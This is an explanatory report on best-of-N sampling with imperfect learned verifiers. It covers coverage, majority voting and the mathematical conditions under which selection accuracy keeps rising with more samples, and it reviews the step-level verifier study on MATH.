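# Imperfect learned verifiers whose selection accuracy keeps rising with more samples

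## What is best-of-N selection, and why might more samples make it worse?

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Best-of-N selection uses this variation. One model, the generator, writes N candidate solutions to a question. A second model, the verifier, scores how likely each candidate is to be correct, and the system returns the highest-scoring candidate. The generator doesn't need to be retrained. This report covers only learned verifiers, which estimate correctness and can be wrong, unlike a proof checker, which can settle whether a formal proof is valid.

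*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI paper that tried the method on school arithmetic, includes a problem in which Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The correct answer for Jeff's share is 80. One wrong solution in the paper sets Brad's share at 25 and arrives at 100 for Jeff. Another gives Brad the whole 100 dollars and multiplies by four to get 400. Suppose a generator writes four candidates, ending in 80, 100, 400 and 100, and the verifier scores them 0.7, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 (invented scores). Best-of-4 returns 400, although one of the candidates was correct. The smaller of the paper's two systems, with 6 billion parameters, did return the 400 solution, while the larger, with 175 billion, returned 80. These samples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens. But the 400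 solution is a good example of a convincing wrong answer, meaning a solution with a wrong final answer that the current verifier scores highly.

### Coverage

No selector can return a correct solution that the generator never wrote. Coverage, which many papers call pass@N, is the probability that at least one of the N candidates is correct, and it is the ceiling for any method of choosing among them. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the rest, then one sample misses with probability 1 − p and all N miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so

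coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.2, coverage is 20% for one sample, 67% for five, 89% for ten and 99.9% for 32. Going from N samples to N + 1 adds p(1 − p)^N to coverage. This gain shrinks as N grows but is never negative, because a new sample cannot remove an earlier correct one.

The p in the formula belongs to a single question, and putting a benchmark's average into it gives badly inflated numbers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works through a case. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves an average problem from a set of competition mathematics questions 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The solve rates measured problem by problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. So on a whole benchmark coverage goes on creeping upward long after the easy questions have nothing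 more to give. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 samples per problem from the same model on the same kind of question, and found coverage of 82.9% at 100 samples and 98.44% at 10,000. (They estimated the value for k samples by counting the correct solutions in the full pile and working out what share of all possible k-sized subsets would contain none of them. This is much less noisy than drawing k samples once.)

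Coverage in these experiments counts only final answers, and a model can reach the right one through bad reasoning. If most rare successes were lucky guesses, a verifier would have no sound reasoning to detect in them. But Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to grade-school problems and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, including most of those from problems the model rarely solves.

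### Majority voting

The obvious way to choose an answer without a verifier is majority voting, also known as self-consistency, which returns the final answer that occurs most often among the candidates. A verifier has to beat this baseline to be worth using. Majority voting can work even when most candidates are wrong, because the correct answer only needs more votes than any single wrong answer, and wrong answers are often scattered. In an experiment from Hou's (2026) *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, a model with 1 billion parameters got grade-school problems right 20.9% of the time with one sample and 45.5% of the time with a vote over 32.

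But majority voting eventually stops improving, because as samples accumulate the observed frequencies approach the model's own probabilities and the vote settles on the model's most likely answer. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that as the number of samples N grows, the accuracy of majority voting converges exponentially fast to the share of questions whose most probable answer is correct. On any single question, a large enough vote is therefore either almost always right or almost always wrong. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that produces the correct answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46% of the time. With enough samples from this model, the vote will almost always pick the wrong answer.

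When a question has several acceptable answers, the most probable answer can be wrong even if most samples are right. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where four valid answers each make up 15% of the samples and one invalid answer makes up 40%. Voting selects the invalid answer, although 60% of the samples are valid.

The gap between the vote and the ceiling also appears with a larger, newer model. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) sampled Qwen3.5-27B on 1,837 multiple-choice questions about videos. Going from 8 samples to 16 raised coverage from 78.8% to 82.5%, but the vote's accuracy rose only from 58.9% to 59.0%. The best verifier in that comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 62.0% with 8 samples, but that figure includes some correct answers that none of the candidates contained.

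With a verifier, unlike with a vote, a correct solution that appears only once in a thousand samples can still win if it gets the top score, but so can a wrong one. Weighted voting combines the two methods by adding up the verifier's scores for each final answer, so that one high score counts for less. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) found that with 128 samples, plain best-of-N trailed weighted voting by an average of more than 10 points across its tasks.

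### Kinds of verifier, and the problems they work on

The names for learned verifiers describe different aspects of them, so one model can earn several at once.

An outcome-supervised verifier (ORM, for outcome-supervised reward model) learns only from whether whole solutions reach the right final answer. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by its final answer and trained the verifier to predict the label, so a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning still counted as good. A step-level verifier (PRM, for process reward model) learns to judge each step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label the steps, and scored a whole solution by multiplying the verifier's probabilities that each step was correct. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning about a candidate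 before giving a verdict. In self-verification, the model that wrote the candidates also checks them. It may well write out its reasoning as it checks, which makes it a generative verifier too.

Most of the experiments use three sources of mathematics problems. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues built, has 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. MATH is much harder. It originally had 7,500 training and 5,000 test problems, but Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of the test problems into their training data and kept 500, chosen at random, for testing. Other researchers now use those 500 as a benchmark called MATH-500. Brown and colleagues' coverage figures come from 128 MATH problems. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. In all three, a program can compare the final answer with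 a key, which makes it possible to grade hundreds of candidates per problem.

### Three accuracies

We can't infer how well best-of-N will perform from the statement that a verifier is "90% accurate", because three different quantities have similar names.

The verifier's accuracy on a single response is the share of individual candidates that it judges correctly. Selection accuracy is the share of questions on which the selected candidate is correct, and this is what a user of the system gets. Conditional selection accuracy counts only the questions on which at least one candidate is correct, so it leaves out the cases that no verifier could have rescued. Iyengar writes the relation between the last two as a product:

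selection accuracy = coverage × conditional selection accuracy.

Hou's experiment separates all of these cleanly because its verifier is artificial. Hou took a program that grades answers against the key, flipped each verdict with 10% probability, and used the result to choose among 32 candidates on 512 GSM8K questions.

| Measure | Counted over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's accuracy on a single response | individual candidates | 90% |
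| Coverage | all questions | 77.2% |
| Selection accuracy | all questions | 53.1% |
| Conditional selection accuracy | questions with a correct candidate | about 69% (53.1 ÷ 77.2) |

With no flipped verdicts, selection accuracy equalled coverage. A 10% error rate on single responses lowered selection accuracy by 24 points, because flipped verdicts let wrong candidates tie with correct ones. If only one of 32 candidates is correct, about three of the 31 wrong ones will be marked "correct", and the right candidate will tie with them if its own verdict isn't flipped. Overall, a system that breaks ties at random returns the right candidate about 27% of the time. Accuracy on single responses also depends heavily on how many candidates are wrong. On a question where nine candidates in ten are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything is 90% accurate but doesn't help choose between them.

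Selection accuracy and conditional selection accuracy can move in opposite directions as samples are added. In Brown and colleagues' MATH experiment, which tested voting, a learned reward model, and both together, the selection method that improved most between 100 and 10,000 samples rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. Dividing by coverage gives a conditional selection accuracy of about 49% at 100 samples and 42% at 10,000. The method became less likely to pick a correct candidate when one was present, but overall accuracy still rose slightly because more questions had a correct candidate. A paper that plots only one of these measures can therefore mislead readers about the other.

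Some papers narrow the denominator further. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) counts only questions whose samples include both a correct and an incorrect answer, because every selector scores the same on the rest. That is reasonable, but it gives lower figures than conditional selection accuracy, since it drops the questions on which every candidate is correct.

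### The decline of 2021

Coverage never falls as N grows, so if selection accuracy falls, the verifier's choices must be getting worse faster than coverage improves. Cobbe and colleagues saw this in 2021 with a 6-billion-parameter verifier trained on 100 solutions per problem. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose up to 400 samples per test problem and then began to drop. They suggested, but did not separately test, that a longer search is more likely to find "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". The coverage formula also gives the chance of finding such a solution. Suppose that one sample in 500 contains a mistake the verifier misses and scores above every correct solution. The chance of drawing at least one is 1% with 5 samples, 55% with 400 and 86% with 1,000, and whenever that happens the verifier picks a wrong solution. Cobbe and colleagues also found that with 3,200 samples it was best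 to let roughly the 30 top-ranked solutions vote on the answer, which fits the idea that the single highest score had become a poor guide. Chen and colleagues later cited the decline as a reason to look for other ways of choosing. Yet in 2023 Lightman and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, tested a step-level verifier on up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and its accuracy kept rising. This result needs explaining, because that verifier also made mistakes that more samples could have exposed.

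## When can an imperfect verifier keep improving?

A verifier can make many mistakes and still select more accurately with every added sample, as long as its mistakes aren't concentrated among its very highest scores. This follows from a short calculation about a single question.

### The condition for one question

Suppose the generator's samples are independent. Let F(s) be the share of responses to the question that get a score of s or lower, and let η(s) (eta) be the probability that a response with score s is correct. The winning score is at most s only if all N candidates score at most s, which happens with probability F(s)^N. A winner with score s is correct with probability η(s). Averaging η over the possible winning scores gives the accuracy of best-of-N:

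accuracy(N) = ∫ η(s) d[F(s)^N].

N appears only in F(s)^N, the distribution of the winning score, and a larger N shifts that distribution toward higher scores. So if η never falls as s rises, accuracy never falls as N rises. Adding one candidate to a set of N shows the same thing without the integral. If the new candidate scores below the current winner, nothing changes, and if it scores higher, it replaces the winner with a response that is at least as likely to be correct.

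This condition is fairly easy to meet. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, because best-of-N uses only their order. Even if responses with a score of 0.9 are correct only 40% of the time, more samples help as long as responses with higher scores are correct at least that often.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rewrote the integral using percentile ranks instead of scores and proved a converse. The curve of accuracy against N can't have more turning points than the curve of η against score. If accuracy rises and then declines as N grows, η must also turn down somewhere as the score rises.

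They also worked out where in the score range each new sample matters. Sample N + 1 changes the result only if it beats the N before it. The chance that it moves the winner from below a given percentile u to above it is u^N(1 − u), which is largest at u = N/(N + 1). The effect of the 100th sample on accuracy therefore depends mostly on whether η is rising or falling around the 99th percentile, and the effect of the 1,000th depends mostly on the region around the 99.9th. With 64 samples, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1% of responses. A dip in η lower down may never show up in the accuracy curve, because rises on either side can outweigh it. But if η falls over the top end of the score range, accuracy declines once N is large enough.

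### Two verifiers that look alike

An invented example shows how much can depend on a few responses. A generator gets a question right 30% of the time. Two verifiers, A and B, each give every response one of three scores, with these frequencies:

| Score | A: correct responses | A: wrong responses | B: correct responses | B: wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
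| Good | 70% | 9.9% | 79.9% | 9% |
| Low | 20% | 90% | 20% | 90% |

Verifiers A and B perform almost equally well by the usual measures. Both score 80% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones above "low". If we draw one correct and one wrong response at random and count a tie as half, A ranks the correct one higher 85.5% of the time and B 84.6%.

A and B differ in η, the probability that a response with a given score is correct. Correct responses with A's top score make up 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 of everything the generator writes, and wrong ones make up 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0007, so η at A's top score is 0.03/0.0307, or 97.7%. The same calculation gives 75.2% for "good" and 8.7% for "low", so A's η rises with each higher score. B's η rises from 8.7% for "low" to 79.2% for "good", then falls to 4.1% at the top score.

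To get the accuracy of best-of-N, we need the chance that each score wins. "Low" wins only if all N candidates are low, which has probability 0.69^N for both verifiers. A gives its top score to 3.07% of responses, so "top" wins with probability 1 − 0.9693^N. "Good" wins the rest of the time. At N = 16 these chances are 0.3%, 39.3% and 60.5%, and A's accuracy is

0.003 × 0.087 + 0.393 × 0.977 + 0.605 × 0.752 = 0.84.

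For B, which gives its top score to only 0.73% of responses, the base 0.9927 replaces 0.9693.

| N | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 63% | 61% |
| 16 | 84% | 71% |
| 64 | 95% | 51% |
| 256 | 98% | 16% |
| Limit | 97.7% | 4.1% |

B's accuracy peaks at 72% with 11 samples. With 256 samples, at least one candidate is almost certainly correct, but B still picks a wrong one five times out of six. B's fault would also be easy to miss in testing, because if someone labelled 100 random responses to this question, there would be a 48% chance that none of them had the top score.

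### The ROC curve

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same condition through the ROC curve, a standard way to describe a fallible test. A response passes if it scores at or above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of correct responses that pass, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong ones that pass. Lowering the threshold traces a curve from (0, 0), where no responses pass, to (1, 1), where they all do. T(x) is the true positive rate when the false positive rate is x.

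The slope of this curve at a given score compares how common the score is among correct responses with how common it is among wrong ones. Bayes' rule ties the slope to η:

η / (1 − η) = slope × p / (1 − p),

where p is the generator's accuracy with one sample. So η rises with the score exactly when the curve gets steeper towards its lower left end. Such a curve is called concave. In the example, A's slopes are 100, 7.1 and 0.22 from the top score down, which makes its curve concave. B's are 0.1, 8.9 and 0.22, so its curve starts almost flat and then turns steep.

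Dorner and colleagues first proved that a concave curve gives steady improvement for rejection sampling, a relative of best-of-N in which the system draws one response at a time and returns the first to pass a threshold. Its accuracy is just the share of passing responses that are correct. With a concave curve, a stricter threshold costs more samples on average and never lowers this share. They then proved that best-of-N accuracy doesn't fall with N either. For concave curves, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N at the same average number of samples, but the two methods approach the same limit:

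limit = T′(0)p / (T′(0)p + 1 − p).

T′(0) is the slope of the curve at its origin, where the verifier's scores are highest. With p = 0.3, A's slope of 100 gives 30/30.7, the 97.7% in the table, and B's slope of 0.1 gives 4.1%. The formula applies when the curve starts at zero. If some correct responses score above every wrong one, the curve starts above zero and the limit is 100%.

The limit also depends on how hard the question is. On a question that the generator solves only 1% of the time, a slope of 100 gives a limit of 50%. Reaching 95% would take a slope of about 1,900, compared with 44 on the question that the generator solves 30% of the time. The generator produces many more wrong responses for each correct one on a hard question, so the verifier must give top scores to a much smaller fraction of the wrong ones.

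To test the formulas, Dorner and colleagues asked models from the open Qwen3 and Llama families to reason about an answer and then score it from 0 to 10. For most tests they averaged five scores. For a few GSM8K questions, they drew 1,000 responses per question, estimated the ROC curve, and compared the predicted accuracy with simulated best-of-N. The predictions fitted closely, but they had to fit fairly well because the same responses supplied both the curve and the simulation. The result is therefore better evidence that the formula is right than that it can forecast accuracy from other data.

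The tests on whole benchmarks are more informative. Dorner and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter generator with 4-billion- and 32-billion-parameter verifiers on GSM8K and MATH500. Although the theory strictly covers only single questions, rejection sampling did better than best-of-N on these benchmarks when samples were few, and best-of-N caught up later. On GSM8K, the two verifiers gave the same accuracy with few samples, but their accuracies diverged noticeably as samples were added.

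### When the verifier only says yes or no

Some verifiers, such as Hou's artificial one, only accept or reject candidates, so best-of-N picks at random among those accepted. Once N is large enough that at least one candidate nearly always passes, accuracy levels off because more samples only add accepted candidates with the same mix of right and wrong. The plateau is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct.

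Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, give the ceiling for a verifier that accepts every correct response and a share α of the wrong ones:

limit = p / (p + (1 − p)α).

They contrast this with a verifier that never accepts a wrong response but rejects some correct ones. Its accuracy still rises to 100%, only more slowly, so they argue that developers should concentrate on reducing false acceptances. But when a verifier makes both kinds of error, false rejections also lower the ceiling. With p = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the ceiling is 81% if every correct response passes. If a fifth of the correct responses fail, it drops to 77%, because wrong responses then make up a larger share of those that pass.

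If we merge "top" and "good" into "accept", A and B become the same verifier, which is an example of that second case. Its accuracy is 62% at N = 4 and 77% from N = 16 onwards. Keeping "top" as a separate grade raises A's long-run accuracy by 20 points and lowers B's by 73.

A verifier with a finer scale can behave like a yes/no verifier if it often gives the maximum score. In Dorner and colleagues' tests, rejection sampling often stopped after a few samples even when it accepted only answers with the maximum score. On such questions, best-of-N soon has several candidates with that score and no way to choose between them, so more samples can't help much.

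Step-level verifiers accept many faulty steps. Agrawal and colleagues report that one such verifier, Qwen-PRM-7B, recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of faulty ones on PRMBench, which tests judgements of individual steps. These figures are for single steps and a fixed cut-off, so they can't be used in the formula as error rates for whole solutions. A verifier that combines graded scores from many steps may still rank the highest-scoring solutions well.

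### What kind of error reaches the top

So far we have taken η as given. Why would it fall at the highest scores for a real verifier? Gui and colleagues studied a model in which the score is the response's true quality plus a random error that doesn't depend on quality. A response with a very high score may then be good, or it may be bad with an exceptionally large error.

If the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, large errors become rare so quickly that the first explanation becomes more likely as the score rises, and more samples always help. With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common, an enormous error is hardly less likely than a slightly smaller one. The highest scores then carry almost no information about quality, and best-of-N gets closer to picking at random as N grows. The Laplace distribution is an intermediate case, in which quality rises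 to a plateau.

So the number of errors alone doesn't determine whether a verifier keeps improving. A verifier with a lot of Gaussian noise improves slowly but steadily, while a more accurate one with occasional extreme overestimates eventually gets worse. But Gaussian noise is safe only if it is the same for good and bad responses. Gui and colleagues showed that if the noise is largest for bad responses, best-of-N can end up doing worse than random selection.

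*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) compares the scores of correct and wrong responses. Among N candidates, about Np are correct and N(1 − p) are wrong, and best-of-N succeeds if the highest correct score beats the highest wrong one. The paper's main theorem uses extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest of many random draws, to find the limit of accuracy as N goes to infinity. The limit is 100% if correct responses dominate the highest scores, zero if wrong ones do, and something in between if the two stay in balance.

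Suppose the scores of correct and wrong responses are both Gaussian. The highest of n draws from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). The second term keeps growing with n while the mean stays fixed, so the highest score eventually comes from the group with the larger standard deviation, even if its mean is lower. The means matter in the long run only if the standard deviations are equal. Going from one sample to two helps whenever a random correct response outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, which for Gaussian scores means that the correct responses have the higher mean. The tournaments that Chen and colleagues analysed need only a condition of roughly this weaker kind.

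There are therefore four possible patterns. Accuracy can rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then recover, or rise and then fall. The last happens when correct responses have the higher mean and wrong ones have the larger spread. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate number of samples at which the wrong responses catch up:

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. This number is extremely sensitive. With spreads of 1 for correct responses and 1.5 for wrong ones, a gap of 1 between the means gives a turnover at about 7 samples, and a gap of 2 moves it to about 3,000. Two verifiers with the same fault could easily look like opposites in an experiment that stops at a few hundred samples.

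Yano and colleagues also derived how fast accuracy approaches 100% when correct answers dominate the highest scores. With imperfect Gaussian scores, the chance of failure on a question shrinks roughly as a power of N, much more slowly than the (1 − p)^N of a perfect verifier. We should therefore expect a long, slow rise in accuracy from a noisy verifier whose highest scores still go mostly to correct answers.

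### What measured scores look like

Yano and colleagues then used six recent reward models, which are trained to score responses, as verifiers on real responses. The responses came from Brown and colleagues' published sets of 10,000 per problem, covering 2,878 problem-generator pairs in mathematics, formal proof and programming. Four of the reward models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and all were near the top of a public ranking. Correct responses had the higher average score in every setting, but wrong responses often had the larger variance, with the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model as the main exception. Best-of-N fell further behind coverage as N grew, and in some settings its accuracy declined.

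Yano and colleagues take the variances as a possible sign that such declines are common in practice, but the variances alone do not prove this.

A verifier that gives some wrong responses extremely low scores also has a large variance in its scores for wrong responses, but those low-scoring responses are never selected. Selection depends on the upper tail, which a symmetrical curve fitted to all the scores can estimate poorly.

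Gui and colleagues measured the top of the range more directly and found fewer problems. They scored a public collection of 32 responses per prompt with 13 reward models on five tasks, for 65 combinations. In 59 of these, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct at least as often as the average response. The other six were all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. On that set, one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, peaked at two samples and had lost 5.9 points by 32. Three others were already worse than a random pick at two samples, including Nemotron-340B, which has 340 billion parameters and lost 7.6 points.

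Selecting from more samples looked safer in mathematics. Gui and colleagues had four reward models score 256 answers per problem on MATH-500 and GSM8K, and found no statistically supported decline in accuracy when the models received both the question and the answer. A decline did appear when they gave one reward model, Tulu, only the answer. Its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at four samples and fell by 6 points by 256. When they kept the usual format and masked the question, the decline was no longer statistically supported, so the unusual input format may have caused it.

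The two papers are compatible because Yano and colleagues had 10,000 responses per problem, enough to include rare high-scoring mistakes that a sample of 32 or 256 would usually miss.

### Why small N doesn't settle large N

Dorner and colleagues proved that a verifier's best-of-N accuracy up to any fixed number of samples doesn't determine its accuracy with more. For any verifier whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any number of samples n, there are two other possible verifiers whose accuracy is as close as you like to the first one's up to n samples. Beyond that, the accuracy of one eventually approaches zero and the accuracy of the other approaches 100%. If we know that the ROC curve is concave, we can rule out the fall, but the early results still put no useful upper bound on what more samples could achieve.

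Gui and colleagues show that if two verifiers differ only in the top share δ of responses, their accuracies with N samples differ by at most N × δ. A fault confined to one response in 100,000 can therefore change accuracy by less than two percentage points at 1,860 samples, but at a million samples it could determine which response is selected for almost every question. In one of their simulations, the errors came from a distribution with tails only slightly heavier than a Gaussian's. In theory, the quality of the selected response must then eventually fall back to that of a randomly chosen response, but it was still rising when the simulation ended at 512 samples.

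These results show what is possible, but real verifiers may be less extreme. In Gui and colleagues' collection, limiting N reliably helped in only 9 of 130 test splits. A measure of correctness at the top of the score range predicted these cases very well, but so did the verifier's accuracy at ranking correct responses above wrong ones, and the difference between the two predictors was within the margin of error. Verifiers that fail at the top are apparently often poor elsewhere too, unlike verifier B, whose numbers were chosen to separate the two kinds of failure.

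### Averages that hide declining questions

The conditions above apply to a single question, but experiments usually report the average over a benchmark. The integral also holds for the average if η is first averaged over questions at each percentile. However, a rising average means only that gains on some questions outweigh any losses on others.

Suppose that on 95% of a benchmark's questions the verifier behaves like A, and on the other 5% like B. Average accuracy is 63% at 4 samples, 83% at 16, 92% at 64 and 94% at 256. A plot of it would look like a verifier that keeps improving. Meanwhile, accuracy on one question in twenty has dropped from 71% to 16% between 16 and 256 samples. (With still more samples the average would slip back to 93%, a change that most experiments are too small to detect.)

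In Yano and colleagues' data, wrong responses scored higher on average than correct ones on 11% of problems. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, going from one sample to two lowers accuracy on those problems and raises it on the other 89%.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports tests of best-of-N selection, with three kinds of verifier error, on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. Over all 60 cases, the rate of safely completed tasks rose from 43.8% with one sample to 47.0% with 75. That average doesn't show the decline in one group of human-safety tasks, where the rate under one of the three errors fell from 82% at 30 samples to 70% at 75. The researchers picked out that group because it showed the effect strongly, so it doesn't indicate how common such declines are.

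## What did the step-level verifier tested on 1,860 solutions per problem show?

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a step-level verifier and had it choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems. It picked one with the right final answer 78.2% of the time. An outcome-supervised verifier built on the same model reached 72.4% on the same solutions, and majority voting reached 69.6%. The step-level verifier led at every number of samples, and its lead widened as the number grew. These scores were high for the time. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about the work, Lightman (2023) said the best result on MATH was 6.9% when the dataset came out and 50.3% just before GPT-4.

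### The generator and the two verifiers

The generator came from the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next token. The researchers trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. To make it put each step of a solution on its own line, they then had it write solutions to MATH training problems, kept those that reached the right answer, and trained it on them for a single pass. They never trained it to earn high scores from a verifier, which could have taught it to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. A convincing wrong answer could therefore turn up only by chance.

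Human labellers read each solution one step at a time and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were valid but unhelpful, or subtly misleading. Lightman said in the talk that many of the labellers were PhD students in mathematics and physics who wanted work similar to a teaching assistant's. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one method. Before starting the main phase, each labeller had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions, so the researchers accepted some noise in the labels. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

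For training, the researchers used step labels only up to the first mistake in each solution, which keeps the comparison with outcome supervision fairly simple. For a correct solution, both kinds of supervision indicate that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both indicate that there is a mistake, but only the step labels show where the first one is.

The step-level verifier learned to predict the label after each step, so one pass over a solution gives a probability for every step. The solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of 0.90, but if one of them drops to 0.30, the score falls to 0.27. A solution gets a high score only if every step has a high probability. Multiplying also penalises length slightly, since thirty steps at 0.99 give only 0.74.

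Lightman and colleagues also tried using the lowest step probability as the score, and tried counting neutral steps as wrong. The four combinations solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of the test problems. The headline figure is the highest of the four, but it is only four problems out of 500 above the lowest.

The outcome-supervised verifier largely followed Cobbe and colleagues' recipe, again with 100 random solutions per problem. Its prediction at the last token was the solution's score.

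### Training on convincing wrong answers

After a first phase that produced about 5% of the labels, the researchers collected the rest in ten rounds. In each round, the generator wrote many solutions to each problem, the current verifier ranked them, and the labellers received mainly the highest-ranked solutions with wrong final answers. The researchers then retrained the verifier on all the labels so far. They didn't choose solutions at random because labelling is expensive and many wrong solutions contain obvious errors that the verifier can already detect.

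For each convincing wrong answer, the verifier gave a high score to a solution that must have at least one wrong step, and the labels show which step it should have caught. This procedure corrects the verifier at the top of its score range, where mistakes do the most damage when N is large.

It also skewed the training data heavily toward wrong solutions. Only 13.2% of the solutions from the ten rounds ended in a correct answer, compared with 85.1% in the first phase. But 74.1% of the labelled steps were still correct, since a wrong solution usually contains many sound steps.

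The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the large experiment with random solutions and see whether this selection helped. "We only got one go at the whole process using GPT-4," Lightman said. They ran the test with smaller models instead, using the large step-level verifier in place of human labellers. A small verifier, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The researchers then built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the highest-scoring wrong ones and 20% were the highest-scoring of those that remained.

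They estimated that this selection was 2.6 times as data-efficient as random sampling, judged by accuracy at N = 500. At that rate, training on about 77 selected solutions per problem would give the same accuracy as training on 200 random ones. The estimate comes from the slopes of fitted lines, and the result for the largest selected training set fell slightly below its line. The researchers suspected that taking 200 solutions from a pool of 1,000 left too little variety.

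The small experiment doesn't fully support the method used in the large one, because it kept the same selecting verifier throughout. When the researchers retrained that verifier between rounds, they saw instability they couldn't diagnose, and the final verifiers were no better. Ten rounds of correction may have kept the verifier from selecting some wrong solutions at large N, but the researchers didn't compare the accuracy curves with and without those rounds.

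Human labels for solution steps remained expensive. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes cheaper methods, which usually infer a step's quality from final outcomes, and notes that finding the first error in a solution is still difficult. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), other researchers have replaced human labellers with formal verification tools.

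### Where the extra samples helped

| Method at N = 1,860 | Problems solved, out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Step-level verifier | 391 | 78.2% |
| Outcome-supervised verifier | 362 | 72.4% |
| Majority voting | 348 | 69.6% |

The gain from more samples came partly from correct solutions that the generator rarely writes. One test problem asks for a simplification of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The generator solved it in only 0.1% of attempts, or about two of the 1,860, because it is hard to see which trigonometric identities will help. The verifier gave its highest score to a correct solution, with the answer −√3, which a vote would almost certainly have missed. The researchers hand-picked this example, but they also report that the verifier regularly found correct solutions to problems with solve rates of a few percent.

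Lightman said the verifier was particularly good at checking single steps of arithmetic. He gave this as part of the reason that letting the generator use tools such as a calculator had not yet raised the result above 78%. The verifier was already discarding most of the solutions that a calculator would have corrected.

Weighted voting made no noticeable difference, whereas Cobbe and colleagues had improved their results by letting their top-ranked solutions vote. If convincing wrong answers had often ranked first in the newer experiment, voting would probably have helped there too, so this is indirect evidence that the highest scores were fairly reliable.

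Lightman and colleagues also divided the problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them. The step-level verifier performed best in all five, and more samples helped most on the hardest group, where a correct solution can take hundreds of attempts. On the easiest group, the outcome-supervised verifier's accuracy fell slightly as N grew, which the researchers attributed to adversarial solutions that it wrongly rated highly. The step-level verifier's accuracy held steady on the same solutions.

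Easy problems are a good place to look for this kind of decline, because coverage is soon nearly complete and more samples mostly give wrong solutions more chances to outscore the right ones. Cobbe and colleagues also found their decline on relatively easy problems. But a fifth of the test set is only 100 problems, so a slight fall means that a handful of answers changed, which would be weak evidence without the earlier result.

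### Do the step labels explain the lead?

The large-scale comparison doesn't settle this, because the verifiers' training sets differed in more than the kind of label. The outcome-supervised verifier learned from over ten times as many solutions, all of them random, while the step-level verifier learned mainly from convincing wrong answers. The researchers also trained an outcome-supervised verifier on a mixture of PRM800K's solutions and random ones, but it performed no better. That test wasn't quite equal either, because they had chosen most of the PRM800K solutions because the step-level verifier overrated them, and the outcome-supervised verifier never had ten rounds of training on its own worst mistakes.

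So Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with small models, pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute than GPT-4. A small generator wrote up to 200 solutions per problem, and the researchers trained three kinds of verifier on identical solutions, changing only the labels:

- **Step labels.** The large step-level verifier marked each step up to the first one it judged wrong.
- **Whole-solution labels from the large verifier.** A solution counted as correct only if the large verifier accepted every step.
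- **Answer-key labels.** A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right.

The large verifier rejected a step if it assigned a probability above 20% to a negative label. The researchers chose this low threshold because the verifier tended to rate steps too favorably.

Step labels gave the best results at N = 500, whatever the size of the training set. Whole-solution labels from the large verifier came second, noticeably ahead of labels based on the answer key. Comparing pairs of label types helps separate two causes of the step-level verifier's advantage.

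Step labels and whole-solution labels from the large verifier reflect the same judgements. The only difference is that step labels show where the first error is, which Lightman and colleagues describe as an advantage in credit assignment. A verifier that learns only that a 20-step solution failed has to infer which step was at fault. This is especially difficult on hard problems, because most solutions contain an error and one more "wrong" label adds little information.

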